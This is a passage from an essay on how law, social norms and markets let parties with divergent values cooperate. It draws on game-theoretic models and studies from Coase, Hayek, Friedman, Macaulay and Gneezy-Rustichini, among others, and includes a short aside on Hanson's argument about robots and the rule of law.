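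So the buyers can disagree widely about what is wrong and still enforce the same rules, provided they are patient. A buyer who valued next period's profit only half as much as this period's would stay out even if the public classification matched her own standard perfectly.

A buyer who has been cheated has reason to carry out her threat to boycott the seller, because doing so helps deter future cheating, even though the boycott cannot recover her loss and adds to it. If she goes on buying, the others will notice and conclude that the public classification no longer serves her well enough to be worth defending. Nobody will then expect another joint boycott, and the seller will go back to cheating.

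The public classification needs certain qualities if both buyers are to support it:

- It must be general, meaning that it covers the interests of both, because neither will pay to uphold rules that protect only the other. General wording also helps, since whoever writes the rules cannot foresee every buyer's circumstances.
- It must be stable, because a boycott today buys protection tomorrow only if the rules stay roughly the same.
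- It should be open, so that a buyer with unusual needs can explain them when a dispute arises and expect the ruling to take them into account.

Legal philosophers have long listed these features among the marks of the rule of law, usually because they are fair or because people need rules they can plan around. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the features follow from what it takes to keep self-interested people punishing together, though some follow less strictly than others. The requirement that the rules cover both buyers follows directly from the mathematics, but Hadfield and Weingast assume stability at the outset and argue for openness informally. They also don't address how a community chooses one set of rules over another.

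By Weber's test, this arrangement would be convention, because no special staff punishes violators. Hadfield and Weingast call it law because an identifiable body deliberately decides what counts as wrongful and can revise that decision. The diamond dealers' arbitrators did much the same job. Hadfield and Weingast also cite medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and modern international trade as examples of legal order without a central enforcer.

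The model has two serious limits. The first, which Hadfield and Weingast point out themselves, is that if a boycott by two members of the elite is enough to deter the seller, the rules can leave out a peasant who also buys from him, because nobody needs the peasant's help. The second is that every buyer in the model is indispensable to the boycott. Among a thousand buyers, one who kept buying would barely weaken it, so each would be tempted to leave the boycott to the others. The model therefore fits a small community of merchants, or perhaps a handful of powerful states, better than a large public.

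### Rules that need no punishment

Some laws work with hardly any enforcement. In the common-rule game, suppose an official publicly announces Y, the rule that B prefers. If A expects B to follow the announcement, A will follow it too, despite preferring X, because A gets 1 by following Y and 0 by holding out for X.

A focal point, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York on a given day if the two had not agreed on a place or time. More than half named Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone named noon. McAdams argues that governments are unusually good at creating focal points. New laws attract publicity, and an official announcement stands out from competing advice. Officials may also gain a reputation for predicting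 what people will do. A law can coordinate people in this way even if they neither think it just nor fear a fine.

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested part of the theory with a game that resembles a property dispute. Each of two players either insisted or gave way. If only one insisted, that player gained $2 and the other gained nothing. If both gave way, each gained $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1. Participants in groups of 10 to 14 played about nine rounds, each with a new partner. In some groups, the experimenter spun a pointer before each round, and it landed on one of the two outcomes in which only one player insists. In other groups, a fellow participant, chosen either by lot or on merit, recommended one of those outcomes. A control group received no guidance.

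If everyone followed the pointer, players would average $1 a round, compared with 50 cents if each chose at random with even odds. But a player directed to give way would earn nothing by doing so, which made the game a demanding test. Players still tended to reach the outcome that the message indicated, even when it came from the pointer. A participant's recommendation had a significantly stronger effect than the pointer only when that participant had earned the role on merit.

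Nobody in the experiment passed a law, and the players had only a dollar or two at stake in each round. A focal point also cannot solve the restraint game, because an official's announcement, like a promise, does not change the payoffs. McAdams does not claim that the effect matters more than penalties do. According to Rasmusen, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer would object that custom or a trade association could settle such matters without a government. Rasmusen replies that a government's suggestion is useful in large part because people expect one another to follow it. This gives governments an advantage, although custom and trade associations can also settle such matters.

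### Peaceable law or the right values

If law can guide people who neither share values nor like the rules, agreement on values may matter less than it seems. The economist Robin Hanson argued this about future robots, including AI systems, in his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law To Values*. He had just attended a workshop where most of the two dozen experts thought it very important for robots to have the right values.

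Hanson compared living with robots to choosing a country to move to. Most people would ask whether they could prosper there and be safe from theft and violence, and would care little how the residents answered a survey about values. Early robots would not be vastly more capable than people and, like immigrants, would make useful partners as long as they kept the peace. Living among much more capable robots would be like retiring abroad, because people would have little work to offer and would depend on the robots to respect their property. Hanson thought that people could live comfortably on their savings if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves.

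That condition gives the robots their own reason to uphold the law. But it could fail, as the peasant in Hadfield and Weingast's example shows. If the robots can punish one another's breaches without human help, they can keep the law among themselves and drop people from it.

One commenter objected that robots will do whatever their makers build them to do. If makers can build robots to value obeying the law, they can also give them other values, so nobody has to choose between the two. This is a good objection when makers instil obedience, although other values might be harder to specify or check. It is much weaker for neighbours, firms and states, which nobody designs. Another commenter liked Hanson's goal of a mutually acceptable law but said that such a law must also stop any one party from gathering all the power.

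### Who chooses the law

People with different values will also disagree about which laws are acceptable. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, analyses the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off. Requiring more votes to pass a law lowers each party's risk of having to live with laws it dislikes, but the parties then spend more time and effort reaching agreement.

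Suppose five parties are deciding how many votes it should take to pass a law, and a party loses 20 units of value if it is outvoted. A law that needs three votes can override up to two parties. A party that doesn't know which side it will be on therefore has up to a two-in-five chance of being outvoted, which is an expected loss of up to 8. Agreement gets harder to reach with each extra vote required, and much harder at unanimity, where any party can hold out for a special favour.

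| Votes needed | Expected cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if being outvoted costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 80 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 61 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 28 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A simple majority has the lowest cost, at 11. If being outvoted costs 100 instead of 20, unanimity has the lowest cost. Buchanan and Tullock therefore saw nothing special in majority rule and expected people to want different voting rules for different subjects. They also asked whether a matter needed a collective decision at all. If leaving it to private dealings cost each party only 10, that would be better than any of the voting rules when being outvoted costs 20.

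Divergent values probably raise both costs, because parties that disagree deeply lose more when outvoted and find it harder to reach agreement. Law would then cost each party more, but the best voting rule might not change. If both costs rose fivefold, for example, requiring three votes would still be best, while each party's total cost would rise from 11 to 55.

The calculation assumes that the parties don't know which side they will be on. A party that expects to lose every vote should count the full 20, which brings its total to 23 under majority rule, compared with 20 under unanimity. It therefore has good reason to demand a veto, which the others have good reason to refuse. Zdybel also warns that vested interests can slip clauses that serve only themselves into a designed code, because people cannot reject one clause without endangering the coordination that the whole code provides.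 Vested interests find custom harder to capture in this way.

### Who restrains the enforcer

John Locke thought it absurd that people would seek protection from one another by submitting to an absolute sovereign, as Hobbes proposed. He compared this to seeking protection from polecats and foxes by submitting to a lion. A written limit on the sovereign's power does not protect people unless somebody enforces it.

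In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Weingast proposed that citizens can restrain a ruler if they act together. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. Suppose the ruler takes 3 from group A and gives 1 to group B. If both groups resist, each spends 1 and the ruler fails. If only A resists, the ruler succeeds. To help A, B would have to spend 1 and give up the 1 it got from the ruler, so in a single round it doesn't resist.

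B has more reason to help if it could be the next victim. If the groups stop defending each other and the ruler picks his victim at random in each later round, B loses 3 half the time and gains 1 half the time, an average loss of 1 per round. It should then help A as long as it values the next round at two thirds or more of the present one. But if the ruler can convince B that he will always target A, B gains 1 every round and never helps.

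Weingast interpreted England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 this way. The Tories had supported the Crown's attacks on the Whigs, but James II then turned on the Tories too, and the two parties joined to remove him. The settlement that followed specified what a monarch could not do, which gave both parties a public test for when to resist again.

A constitution works here much as the public classification does for the buyers. Divergent values make a constitution harder to use, because one group may be outraged by an act that the other considers good policy, and the ruler only needs to keep the two groups from agreeing.

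### Why people obey

Most people obey most laws without making these calculations. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and spoke to about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the law was legitimate said they obeyed it more, and legitimacy mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be punished. Their view of its legitimacy depended heavily on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly, and less on whether they had got the outcome they wanted.

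Tyler's finding is encouraging for parties with divergent values, who may be able to agree that a procedure was fair even when they cannot agree on its result. Legitimacy also reduces the penalty needed to enforce a law. If a party would gain 1 by breaking a law it respects, but doing so feels like a loss of 0.6, an expected penalty of just over 0.4 is enough to deter it. But Tyler relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, mostly in everyday matters such as speeding and littering, and he studied individuals, not firms or governments.

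McAdams and Nadler describe an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2002) in which groups of three could contribute money to a common fund. Each member always earned more by keeping the money, even after a small fine. When the members had voted for the fine themselves, they contributed three times as much as when the experimenter imposed it or when there was no fine. They may have respected the rule because they had chosen it. Or, as McAdams and Nadler suggest, voting for the fine let members show one another that they meant to contribute.

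Respect for law is also hard to create where it does not exist. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast complain that theories built on such respect don't explain where it comes from, and that telling a country with weak institutions to instil it is not useful. Some of this respect may also be fragile. Rasmusen distinguishes believing in the law's authority on principle from being willing to obey only while everyone else does. He finds the more fragile attitude in two gamekeepers in Shakespeare's *Henry VI, Part 3*, who capture the deposed king they had once sworn to obey. When the king accuses them of breaking their oath, they answer that they were his subjects only while he was king.

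## The case for markets

In a market, people who disagree can each buy something different, and they can trade without agreeing on what the goods are for. A law, by contrast, also binds the people who voted against it. Markets therefore look like the most promising of the three means for parties whose values diverge, at least if what they want can be divided up and sold.

### Trading without agreeing

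The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, argued that people who can cooperate only on common purposes are bound to be enemies when their purposes differ, because they compete for the same land and tools. Barter lets them be useful to each other instead. Someone who has a horse and wants wheat can trade with someone who has wheat and wants a horse, and both gain without having to approve of each other's plans. They need to agree only on who owns what and how an owner can transfer it. Hayek called the resulting order a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb meaning both "to exchange" and "to turn an enemy into a friend".

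Hayek thought that people are more likely to gain from exchange the more their needs differ. This is nearly the opposite of Parsons's view that a stable society needs shared ultimate values. Hayek did not assume that people are selfish. A monastery that sells beer to support its prayers gains from trade in the same way as a brewer who sells it for personal profit.

Prices extend this cooperation to strangers. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) explains how with the example of tin. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Canning firms that can easily switch to glass do so, and the others pay more. None of them needs to know why the price rose. To get the same result, a central planner would have to find out what every user could do without and how much each one cared. Hayek thought no planner could collect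 that knowledge, partly because only the users know how important their own ends are.

Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, compared markets with voting. If 60 people in a hundred want blue ties and 40 want red, a majority vote gives 40 people a color they don't want, while a shop can sell everyone the color they prefer. He called this "unanimity without conformity". He also thought that elections seldom resolve fundamental differences in values, and that a vote on something people feel deeply about can tear a society apart. Leaving more decisions to the market, he argued, reduces the need for such votes.

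Friedman added that markets protect people with unpopular views, since nobody who buys bread knows whether a communist grew the wheat. He argued that the Hollywood blacklist of suspected communists failed because studios could make money by hiring the people on it. The example also counts against him, because private employers ran the blacklist. He admitted that many private employers turned away people whom Senator McCarthy's supporters had accused, but thought they would have fared worse if the government had been the only employer.

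Ties are an easy case because one man's tie does not interfere with another's. The redwoods in Sunnyvale, by contrast, did interfere with the solar panels, and Friedman accepted that he and his neighbour could not have different amounts of national defence.

### The farmer and the rancher

Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that people can trade over the harm one person's activity does to another. He thought both parties cause the harm in such disputes. In an English case of 1879, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor, but only because the doctor had built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, so Coase thought the question was which harm was more serious.

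His main example was a rancher whose straying cattle destroy a farmer's crops. The table uses the example's figures for crop losses. Suppose also that the rancher has room for three steers and earns $2.50 from each, before any payment to or from the farmer. A fence would cost $9, which is more than all the crops at risk are worth.

| Steers | Total crop loss | Loss added by the last steer | Earnings from the last steer |
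|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $2.50 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 | $2.50 |

The third steer earns the rancher $2.50 but destroys $3 worth of the farmer's crops, so together they do best with two steers. If the law makes the rancher liable for the damage, he keeps two steers, pays the farmer $3 for the crops they destroy and has $2 left.

If the rancher is not liable, he would rather keep three steers. But the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of the third, and the rancher would accept anything over $2.50. If they agree on $2.75, the rancher again keeps two steers and ends up with $7.75, while the farmer loses $5.75 in crops and payments. The farmer will not pay to remove the second steer, because it does only $2 of damage.

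The law decides whether the rancher or the farmer is $5.75 richer, but the herd is the same size either way. Neither of them has to persuade the other that beef matters more than wheat, or admit fault.

The argument holds only if someone has first defined the rights, because otherwise the two men won't know who has to pay whom. Reaching and enforcing the bargain must also cost nothing, and what each man would pay or accept must not depend on who holds the right at the start. Ellickson calls these assumptions "admittedly heroic", and Coase himself noted that a judge's ruling determines how people use the land when bargaining would cost them more than they could gain from it.

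Compensation can also solve the restraint game if the payoffs are money that the parties can transfer. If A pushes ahead while B holds back, B gets 0 instead of 3. A must therefore pay B 3, which reduces A's payoff from 4 to 1. If both push ahead, their payments cancel out.

| | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **A pushes ahead** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 3 by holding back and 1 by pushing ahead, whatever B does. Any payment above 1 would have deterred A, but a payment of 3 also ensures that B loses nothing by holding back alone. Compensation is also more flexible than a ban. If pushing ahead became worth 7 to A, A could pay B 3, keep 4, and leave B no worse off.

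Compensation, like any penalty, deters A only if B can prove the breach often enough. If B can prove it in only one case in four, A expects to pay 0.75 and goes ahead. The same difficulty affects proposals to make AI developers liable for the harm they cause.

If the law leaves both parties free to push ahead, they can buy each other's restraint. A's restraint is worth 3 to B and costs A 1, so both gain at any price between 1 and 3. If each pays the other 2, the payments cancel out, leaving a mutual promise to hold back. That promise failed in the original game because nobody could enforce it. With payments, a party that breaks it loses the 2 it would have received and ends up with 2 instead of 3, but only if somebody makes sure that it doesn't get paid.

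Payments also help in the common-rule game. If both follow A's favourite rule, A gets 3 and B gets 1. A could offer to pay B 1 to agree to that rule, leaving each with 2, the same as their average if they chose the rule by tossing a coin.

### What bargainers hide

Coase's rancher and farmer settle easily because each knows roughly what the deal is worth to the other. Real bargainers often don't know this, and they have reason to mislead each other. A rancher who would accept $2.51 may insist on $2.95, and a farmer who would pay $2.99 may claim he can't pay more than $2.55. The third steer then stays, even though both would have gained from a deal to remove it.

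Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that private information can prevent worthwhile trades whatever bargaining procedure the parties use. In their theorem, a seller owns one indivisible item, and the seller and buyer each privately know what it is worth to them. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. If both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

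Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer who can affect the price by what he says will understate his value. Charging him the seller's value, whatever he says, and paying the seller the buyer's value would remove the temptation. But if the buyer values the item at 0.7 and the seller at 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.7, and an outsider has to supply the other 0.4, which is equal to the entire gain from the trade. An entry fee could not recover this subsidy, because a buyer who values the item at almost nothing expects almost no gain and would stay away. According to the theorem, every procedure that achieves all the worthwhile trades has such a shortfall.

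In this case, the buyer's value exceeds the seller's half the time, by an average of 1/3, so making every beneficial trade would yield an average gain of 1/6. The best rule that needs no subsidy allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This happens 9/32 of the time, with an average gain of 1/2, so the rule yields 9/64 on average, or about 84 percent of the possible 1/6.

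Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson can reach this limit. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If the buyer's value is 0.6 and the seller's is 0.4, the buyer bids about 0.48 and the seller asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a gain of 0.2.

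The buyer and seller miss nearly 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but lose only 16 percent of the possible gain, because the trades they miss are those worth the least. This supports Hayek's view that differences help people trade, since a bargain is most likely to fail when the two parties value the item almost equally.

But the theorem weakens Coase's conclusion that the law does not affect who ends up using a resource. In the example, the original owner keeps the resource 72 percent of the time, although the other party values it more half the time. If a court had given it to the other party first, that party would have kept it 72 percent of the time. In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (2000) found a similar bias towards the starting position in a wider range of bargains and applied the result to Coase's argument.

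The theorem does not apply if both parties know that a trade is worthwhile. If the seller's value is certainly below 0.4 and the buyer's certainly above 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 suits them both. The loss also shrinks when there are many buyers and sellers, since anyone who bluffs is likely to lose the trade to someone else. Friedman considered an exchange truly voluntary only if each side has nearly equivalent alternatives. A buyer of tin usually has such alternatives, but Vargas could get his sunlight only from the neighbours behind him.

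### People a bargain leaves out

Bargaining also becomes harder when many people are involved. Suppose a factory's waste costs 100 households along a stream $20 each, or $2,000 in all. If the law lets the factory pollute and it earns $1,000 by doing so, the households could pay it $11 each to stop. But a household that expects the other 99 to pay can get a clean stream without paying, and if they all reason this way, the factory keeps polluting.

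Giving the right to the households creates the opposite problem. Suppose the factory needs everyone's consent and pollution would earn it $3,000. It could pay each household $20 and have $1,000 left over. But the last household to sign could demand most of that $1,000, so each has a reason to wait. Friedman used a polluted stream as an example of an effect on third parties that markets cannot handle, and he accepted that government might have to deal with such cases.

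Some people affected by a deal cannot bargain over it. If a deal benefits two firms by 2 units each and harms people not yet born by 5 units, the firms will sign it, even though the total effect is a loss of 1 unit.

A market cannot settle which harms people should have to pay for, either. Lawmakers or judges have to decide that before trade starts. A shopkeeper who loses his customers to a better shop suffers real harm, but Hayek thought the law should protect people's property, not its market value. He argued that protecting its value would prevent changes that benefit everyone in the long run. Friedman called property rights "complex social creations" and asked whether a landowner may stop planes from flying overhead. He thought that having a clear and accepted definition of property is often far more important than having any particular one, which makes the choice of property rules a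 common-rule game.

Wealth affects bargains too. A rich man filling his swimming pool can outbid a poor man who needs the same water for drinking, because bids depend on what people can pay as well as how much they care. Hayek conceded that markets do not ensure that more important needs come first, and that nobody can claim the resulting distribution of income is just in itself. His defence was that markets improve everyone's chances, and that the law should aim to improve the chances of a person picked at random. This might persuade someone who doesn't know how rich or poor he will start out, but it is less persuasive to a farmer who already knows he can't afford to pay a rancher to give up a steer.

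Inequality can bring back the political conflict that Milton Friedman hoped markets would avoid. *Ideology and Utopia in Milton Friedman*, a critical essay in the magazine Dissent, borrows the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's argument that people who have to sell their labour or crops without any market power are likely to demand help from the government.

Finally, some people will not trade away a principle even when refusing is expensive. Friedman describes Amish farmers who rejected the federal pension scheme on principle. They would not pay the tax or accept the benefits, so the authorities auctioned some of their livestock to collect the money. He told the story to make a different point, that the scheme was coercive. In a free market for pensions, the farmers could have bought nothing.

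Coase's result can fail when someone won't sell at any price. Suppose a tree owner would never sell her trees but could pay only $10,000 to save them, and a neighbour would pay $15,000 for the light. The trees stay if she has the right to keep them, but come down if he has the right to light, because she can't pay him enough to give it up. Psychologists call values like hers sacred. Some people go further and object to anyone selling certain things, such as votes or kidneys, even when both buyer and seller are willing.

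### A market built by statute

The United States government created a market to address a pollution problem that private bargaining could not have solved. By the late 1980s, many Americans feared that sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power plants was causing acid rain that damaged forests and lakes far downwind. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that Congress set out in 1990 to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The first phase, from 1995, covered the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000, a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year applied to about 3,200 units.

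The government gave plant owners free allowances, which they could use, sell or save. Each allowance covered one ton of emissions, and owners owed a $2,000 fine for each ton they emitted without one. Monitors measured emissions continuously.

Suppose two plants must each cut emissions by ten tons, at a cost of $100 a ton for the first and $500 a ton for the second. If each cuts its own ten, the total cost is $6,000. If the first plant cuts all twenty and sells ten allowances to the second at $300 each, the total falls to $2,000 and each plant is $2,000 better off. As in Hayek's tin market, the plants find the cheaper method themselves, and no official needs to know their costs.

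Power-plant emissions fell 36 percent, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal plants produced 25 percent more electricity. Emissions met the target of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million by 2010. Nearly every plant complied. Estimates of the cost savings range from 15 to 90 percent, depending on which conventional regulation researchers use for comparison.

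Trading caused only part of the early reductions. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of them to railway deregulation, which had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. Still, a law requiring every plant to install the same cleaning equipment might have prevented owners from taking advantage of the cheaper coal.

Coase's argument also helped the programme politically. If trading works smoothly, the final pattern of cuts does not depend on who gets the allowances first, so Congress could hand them out to win support without weakening the cap or making it more expensive to meet. The wider bill passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21, although some people were hostile to selling "rights to pollute".

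Still, trading decided only who would make the cuts. Politicians decided how much pollution to allow, partly by guessing where further cuts would become much more expensive, and partly to satisfy environmental groups and keep a campaign pledge by the new president, George H. W. Bush. The people who breathed the pollution did not take part in the trading, so the price of an allowance reflected the plants' cost of cutting emissions, not the harm the emissions did. That harm was far greater than expected. Later estimates put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against annual costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 percent of the benefits came from better human health, not from the forests and lakes that Congress had meant to protect.

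These figures suggest that a much tighter cap would have been worthwhile, but the 1990 law gave the Environmental Protection Agency no power to lower the cap. In 2005 the agency used other powers to issue a rule that would have cut it by about two thirds. The price of an allowance rose from $273 at the 2004 auction to more than $1,200 in 2005, partly because owners expected allowances to become scarcer.

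North Carolina, other states and several utilities then sued. The states argued that the Clean Air Act requires each state to keep its emissions from spoiling its neighbours' air, but unlimited trading let a plant buy allowances from anywhere, regardless of who lived downwind. On 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a single day. A replacement rule in 2011 limited most trading to plants in the same state.

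Pollution did not return when the market collapsed, because stricter state limits, rather than the national cap, now held emissions down. But the collapse is a warning to anyone who relies on a market created by the government. A power company that cut its emissions early could save its spare allowances to use or sell later, but at the 2012 auction an allowance sold for 56 cents.

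## The case for combining them, and whether they weaken one another

Power companies could trade sulphur dioxide allowances only because Congress had created the allowances and set a fine for polluting without one. Many social scientists think nearly all markets depend on law and norms in similar ways. If so, parties with divergent values should look for a good mixture of the three rather than a single best one. But combining them could also weaken them. A fine may lead people to think they can break a rule as long as they pay, and trading in a market may make people less scrupulous.

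### Contracts that stay in the drawer

In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) studied how manufacturers use contract law. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Many of the companies paid little attention to contract law, even though it is supposed to make it safe for them to deal with one another.

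Often buyers and sellers never formed a contract. A buyer would send an order with its own terms in small print on the back, and the seller would accept on a form whose small print contradicted them. A clerk checked that the goods and the price matched, then filed both forms. One maker of printed packaging audited its orders for a few days in each of four years. Between 60 and 75 percent of the orders had produced no binding contract or no agreement on terms.

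Firms also seldom enforced the contracts they did have. A buyer who cancels an order legally owes the seller its expenses and lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept this. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had been involved in a case that went through trial.

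Firms had other ways to keep each other honest, much as the cattlemen of Shasta County did. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have known each other for 25 years. Some buyers sent "report cards" to a supplier's top managers, and news of a bad supplier spread at trade meetings and country clubs. Firms turned to the law mainly when such ties had failed or when a breach could ruin the business. Car dealers, for example, sued manufacturers that had cancelled their franchises, because they had no future business to protect.

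It is harder to tell how much these firms relied on the law they rarely used. Macaulay thought that legal rights affected negotiations even when nobody mentioned them, because a firm demanding a right is in a better position than one begging for a favour. But he did not study comparable firms without access to courts, so his interviews cannot show how much trade would have survived without contract law. He also warned that his sample, which included 17 machinery makers and no food or textile firms, might be biased. A critic later complained that the study lacked a proper sample and statistics. In a reply reproduced in Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, Macaulay answered that many researchers had found something similar in very different places.

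### What traders need besides a price

Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, argued that personal ties matter in business of all kinds. Dennis Wrong had complained that sociologists portrayed people as too obedient to norms, and Granovetter added that economists portrayed them as too solitary, as if only competition and clever contracts kept traders honest. He thought people mostly trust those they or their friends have already dealt with. Their own experience of a partner is detailed and easy to draw on, and a partner who wants more business has a reason to deal honestly.

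He compared a burning theatre with a burning house. A theatre crowd may stampede because each person fears that the others will, though all would be safer if everyone walked. Family members don't trample one another, he wrote, because each is confident that they can count on the others. Confidence alone would not solve the restraint game, since each party could still exploit the other's restraint. Families do better partly because they care about each other, while business partners depend more on the prospect of future dealings.

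Personal ties can also make wrongdoing easier. An embezzler must first be trusted with the accounts, and a price-fixing ring depends on loyalty among its members. Granovetter's example comes from the close-knit diamond trade, whose system of reputation did not stop the owner of one company from cheating a finance company with invoices for sales that had never happened. His accounting staff helped him. When one of them began to cooperate with investigators, he had her and her assistant murdered. The gunman also killed three CBS technicians who came to their aid.

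In *The social order of markets*, Beckert (2009) identifies three problems that traders cannot solve through prices alone: value, competition and cooperation.

The value problem is that buyers must decide what a thing is worth to them before they can bid for it. Engineers can judge a steel spring by testing it, but a painting's price depends on what critics, curators and collectors think of the artist. Whale watching became a business only after people stopped seeing whales as menacing giants and began seeing them as symbols of freedom and unspoiled nature.

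Perfect competition would leave sellers no profit beyond an ordinary return on their capital, so they try to escape it, for example by forming cartels or making their products hard to compare. Governments forbid some of this through antitrust law, but they also protect sellers from competition in other ways, such as tariffs. Somebody has to decide how much competition there will be, and every choice favours some traders over others.

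The cooperation problem is that either side may cheat. Beckert cites the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. To illustrate, suppose half the cars for sale are good, worth $1,000 to their owners and $1,200 to buyers, and half are bad, worth $400 and $500. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $850. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the $200 gain from each good car is lost. A guarantee can recover that gain, but only if buyers believe that the seller's conscience, his reputation or a court will make him honour it.

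Beckert's argument qualifies Hayek's claim that traders need to agree only on who owns what and how to transfer it. Two people can want a car for opposite purposes, but they still need a common way to judge its condition and some reason to believe each other's promises.

Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar, added a fourth constraint to law, norms and markets in *The New Chicago School* (1998). He called it architecture, meaning the built design of places, objects and software. A driver may slow down because he fears a fine, a passenger's disapproval or a higher insurance premium, but a speed bump slows him even if he cares about none of these. Built design is attractive where values diverge because the driver doesn't have to agree with the speed limit. However, the bump also slows ambulances that a police officer would wave through.

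Lessig stressed that governments can use law to alter the other constraints. To reduce smoking, they can tax cigarettes, pay for a campaign that makes smoking less respectable, or limit the nicotine in each cigarette. He worried that people may not realise the government is responsible for such indirect measures, which makes it harder for them to object.

### Relations for small groups, rules for large ones

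The best mixture depends partly on the number of parties. In a 2003 paper on East Asia's growth and its later financial crisis, the economist John Shuhe Li argued that small groups can govern trade cheaply through personal relations, and large groups through formal rules. Avinash Dixit developed the idea in *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004). Parties who rely on relations don't have to pay for courts, but they must get to know and monitor each new partner. Formal rules require a large investment in courts and records before the first dispute, but after that each additional party adds little cost.

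Suppose relations among *n* parties cost 0.1*n*² in total and rules cost 100 + *n*. The cost of relations rises with *n*² because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *n*.

| Parties | Cost of relations | Cost of rules | Cheaper cost per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1.0 |
| 37 | 136.9 | 137 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 2.0 |

Relations are cheaper up to 37 parties, and rules are cheaper beyond that. The cost per party is highest near that size. This fits Dixit's finding that mid-sized communities can fare worst, because they are too large for gossip to keep everyone honest and too small for courts to be worth their cost.

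Divergent values probably raise the cost of relations, because parties find it harder to predict and forgive one another. If that cost doubled, the crossing point would fall to 25 parties. But the parties would also find it harder to agree on rules, and if the fixed cost of rules doubled too, the crossing point would rise again to about 34. Divergence therefore makes order more costly, but it is less clear that it favours law over norms.

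A mixture can take fewer resources than either rules or relations alone. Suppose 100 parties form 20 groups of five. Relations within each group take 2.5 units, or 50 in all, and rules between the groups take 120. The total is 170, compared with 200 for rules alone and 1,000 for relations alone. This works only if each group can answer for its members. Ostrom found small groups within bigger ones in many of the long-lasting fisheries and irrigation systems she studied.

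The calculation also assumes that formal rules between the groups don't damage relations within them. If the rules made group members less cooperative with each other, and the cost of relations rose from 50 to more than 80, the mixture would lose its advantage.

### Ten shekels for coming late

Some of Macaulay's businessmen thought formal rules did damage relations. They said a detailed contract showed a lack of trust, and the other side would then do only what the contract required. The best-known evidence of such harm comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late.

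Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups at ten private day-care centres for 20 weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. The centres removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

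| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations.

One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often. Suppose a father would pay 15 shekels for the extra time, but thinks there is a 2 percent chance that his child will lose the place if he is late, which he values as a loss of 1,000 shekels. His expected loss is 20 shekels, so he comes on time. When the centre introduces the fine, he concludes that the worst it will do is charge him 10 shekels, so he comes late and is 5 shekels better off. After the centre drops the fine, he still believes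 that its owner is lenient.

The other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Before it, parents may have seen the teacher as a kind person whose patience they should not abuse. Afterwards, they may have seen her as providing a service at a price, which they could buy as often as they liked. If the father had felt guilt worth 20 and the fine removed it, he would again save 20 and pay 10. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

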